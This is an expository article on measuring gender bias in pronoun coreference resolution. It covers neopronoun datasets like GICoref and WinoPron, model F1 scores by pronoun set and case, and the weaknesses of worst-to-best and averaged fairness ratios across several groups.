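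A model may replace "they" with "she" because it assigns a higher probability to the more common pronoun, even if it interpreted the original correctly. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, measured this tendency in continuations of sentences such as "The athlete was waiting on the steps". After neutral nouns, Qwen2.5-32B gave "he" a probability 88% higher than "they".

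### Newer pronouns

Neopronouns, such as xe/xem/xyr, are pronouns coined as alternatives to "he", "she" and "they". Cao and Daumé III's second dataset, GICoref, consists of 95 documents: Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. Forms of "he" make up 27% of its pronouns, forms of "she" 20%, forms of "they" 35% and neopronouns 18%.

The five resolvers tested on MAP scored between 32.5% and 34.3% F1 on GICoref, on a measure that compares whole clusters. One of them, the Stanford neural system, had scored about 60% on OntoNotes. Cao and Daumé III also counted how many pronouns each resolver recognized as mentions, whether or not it linked them correctly. All five found at least 95% of the forms of "he" and "she". On average they found about 90% of the forms of "they" and 13% of the neopronouns, and two resolvers found no neopronouns.

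Unrecognized pronouns cannot account for most of the low F1. Given the mix of pronouns in GICoref, these figures mean that the average resolver missed only about a fifth of the pronouns, while its recall on the whole task was below 30%. The documents also differ from news in other ways, and some people in them change their names or pronouns partway through.

WinoPron, the enlarged version of Winogender, allows a cleaner comparison because each sentence appears with all four pronoun sets. Gautam and colleagues also had to reword 17% of the original templates, in which switching to "they" changed the verb as well ("he was", but "they were"). The F1 scores on the new sentences include:

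| Model | He | She | They | Xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 79.2% | 76.3% | 67.5% | 8.5% |
| CAW-coref | 79.6% | 76.6% | 63.7% | 38.6% |
| SpanBERT-large | 71.5% | 71.6% | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 88.8% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.0% |

LingMess, like CAW-coref, is a dedicated coreference resolver from 2023. It is about as precise on "they" as on "he", but its recall is 78.6% on "he" and only 58.9% on "they". On "xe" its recall is 4.4%, although every link it makes is correct. It fails by leaving these pronouns unlinked, even in simpler sentences that mention only one person. SpanBERT-large and FLAN-T5-xl can resolve "xe" nearly as well as "he".

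Most tests of neopronouns in large language models ask the model to produce the pronoun, not to resolve it. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) told five models which pronouns a person uses and asked them to fill a gap in a sentence. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right form at least 90% of the time for each of eleven pronoun sets. DeepSeek-V3 scored 21% on "he" and 24% on "they". After seeing worked examples, it scored 78% and nearly 100%, so it had probably misunderstood the task. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, a 2025 study of mostly older models, found that the models usually replaced neopronouns with "he" or "she".

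Tang and colleagues also asked models to infer a person's gender from a sentence with a name and a pronoun. When a woman's name appeared with "he", Claude Sonnet 4 gave the expected answer, "male", 41.7% of the time, compared with 98.2% for GPT-4o. This suggests that Claude often gave the name more weight than the pronoun. But the answer key is based on the assumption that a pronoun settles a person's gender, which Cao and Daumé III criticize.

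### He, him and his

The bias ratio treats all forms of a pronoun alike, although some are harder to resolve. On WinoPron, F1 scores differ widely between subject, object and possessive pronouns:

| Model | Subject | Object | Possessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 73.5% | 52.2% | 67.4% |
| SpanBERT-large | 77.2% | 59.5% | 73.6% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 94.7% | 82.5% | 89.7% |

Gautam and colleagues suggest that frequency is part of the reason, since "him" is about half as common as "he" or "his" in language models' training text. They also say that something about their sentences may be responsible.

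These differences can distort the ratio if one gender's test items contain more object pronouns. Suppose a resolver gets 77% of subject pronouns, 60% of object pronouns and 74% of possessives right, regardless of gender. If the masculine items are 50% subject, 10% object and 40% possessive, its accuracy on them is 74.1%. If the feminine items are 40% subject, 20% object and 40% possessive, its accuracy is 72.4%. The ratio is 0.98, although the resolver is equally accurate for both genders on each type of pronoun.

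GAP's feminine and masculine halves may differ in this way because the dataset allows only one snippet per article for each pronoun form. English has separate masculine forms for object and possessive ("him" and "his") but usually uses "her" for both in the feminine. If Webster and colleagues counted "her" as one form, the limit restricted the two genders differently. Kocijan and colleagues' weights do not correct for this.

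A pronoun's grammatical case also affects which occupations a resolver associates with it. In Gautam and colleagues' measure, bias is positive if the resolver links the pronoun to the occupation in both sentences of a pair, and negative if it links the pronoun to the other person in both. SpanBERT-base had a positive bias between "manager" and "them" but a negative one between "manager" and "their". SpanBERT-large had a positive bias between "baker" and "her", "their" and "xyr", but no negative bias between "baker" and "his", so a bias towards one pronoun need not mean a bias against another.

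Gautam and colleagues compared two pronoun forms by dividing the number of occupations with the same bias for both forms by the number with that bias for either. For SpanBERT-large, the overlap was 0.29 between "she" and possessive "her", and 0 between "she" and object "her". These figures are rough because each occupation has only one pair of templates per grammatical case, so rewording a template could change whether an occupation counts as biased.

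### Ratios for more than two groups

The bias ratio cannot simply take in "they" and "xe". Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, point out that measures of this type depend on which group comes first, so they have no obvious extension to three or more groups. One solution is to divide the worst group's score by the best group's, as *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes. Another is to compare all pairs of groups and average the results. For the four models above, dividing the lower score by the higher one in each pair gives:

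| Model | "She" / "he" | Worst / best | Average over all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| CAW-coref | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| SpanBERT-large | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

LingMess and CAW-coref look equally fair in the first column, while the second reflects how badly both handle "xe". But the worst-to-best ratio does not show which group is worst, and it leaves out the groups in between. CAW-coref's ratio would still be 0.48 if its F1 on "they" fell from 63.7% to 40%.

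The worst-to-best ratio also tends to fall as the number of groups grows, even if a resolver is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose a resolver's true accuracy is 70% on every pronoun set and each set has 900 separate test snippets. The expected ratio is about 0.98 with two sets, 0.96 with four and 0.93 with eleven.

Averaging the ratio over all pairs of groups uses every score but can hide poor performance on one group. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) warns that this problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. With n groups, each group is in 2/n of the pairs, which is half of them for four groups and a fifth for ten. If a resolver scored 80% for every group except one, and 8% for that one, its average ratio would be 0.55 with four groups and 0.82 with ten.

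A stricter use of all pairs sets a limit for each of them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a criterion that requires, for any two groups G and G′ with scores m(G) and m(G′),

e^(−ε) ≤ m(G) / m(G′) ≤ e^ε

where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, no group's score may be less than about 90% of another's. The most extreme pair is always the worst and best groups, so this is the same as requiring a worst-to-best ratio of at least e^(−ε), and it has the same weaknesses.

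Evaluators can also compute a separate ratio for each pronoun set, for example by dividing its F1 score by the score for "he". LingMess then gets 0.96 for "she", 0.85 for "they" and 0.11 for "xe". These ratios show which pronouns a system handles worse than "he" and by how much, but they treat "he" as the standard, and a chance error in its score changes every ratio. Publishing the F1 score for each pronoun set alongside the worst-to-best ratio avoids most of these problems.

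As on Counter-GAP, a model can score similarly with two pronouns even when swapping them changes some of its answers, because the gains and losses cancel out. SpanBERT-large resolves about 71% of WinoPron sentences correctly with "he" and 68% with "xe", but it resolves only 60% of the templates correctly with all four pronoun sets. So it gets about 11% of the templates right with "he" but wrong with at least one other pronoun.

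Extending the ratio to natural text would also require new data. GAP's method searches for two names that match the pronoun's gender, but a name does not show whether someone goes by "they" or "xe". Cao and Daumé III had trouble finding suitable text even for 95 documents, because many publications did not allow such pronouns or had only recently begun to allow them.
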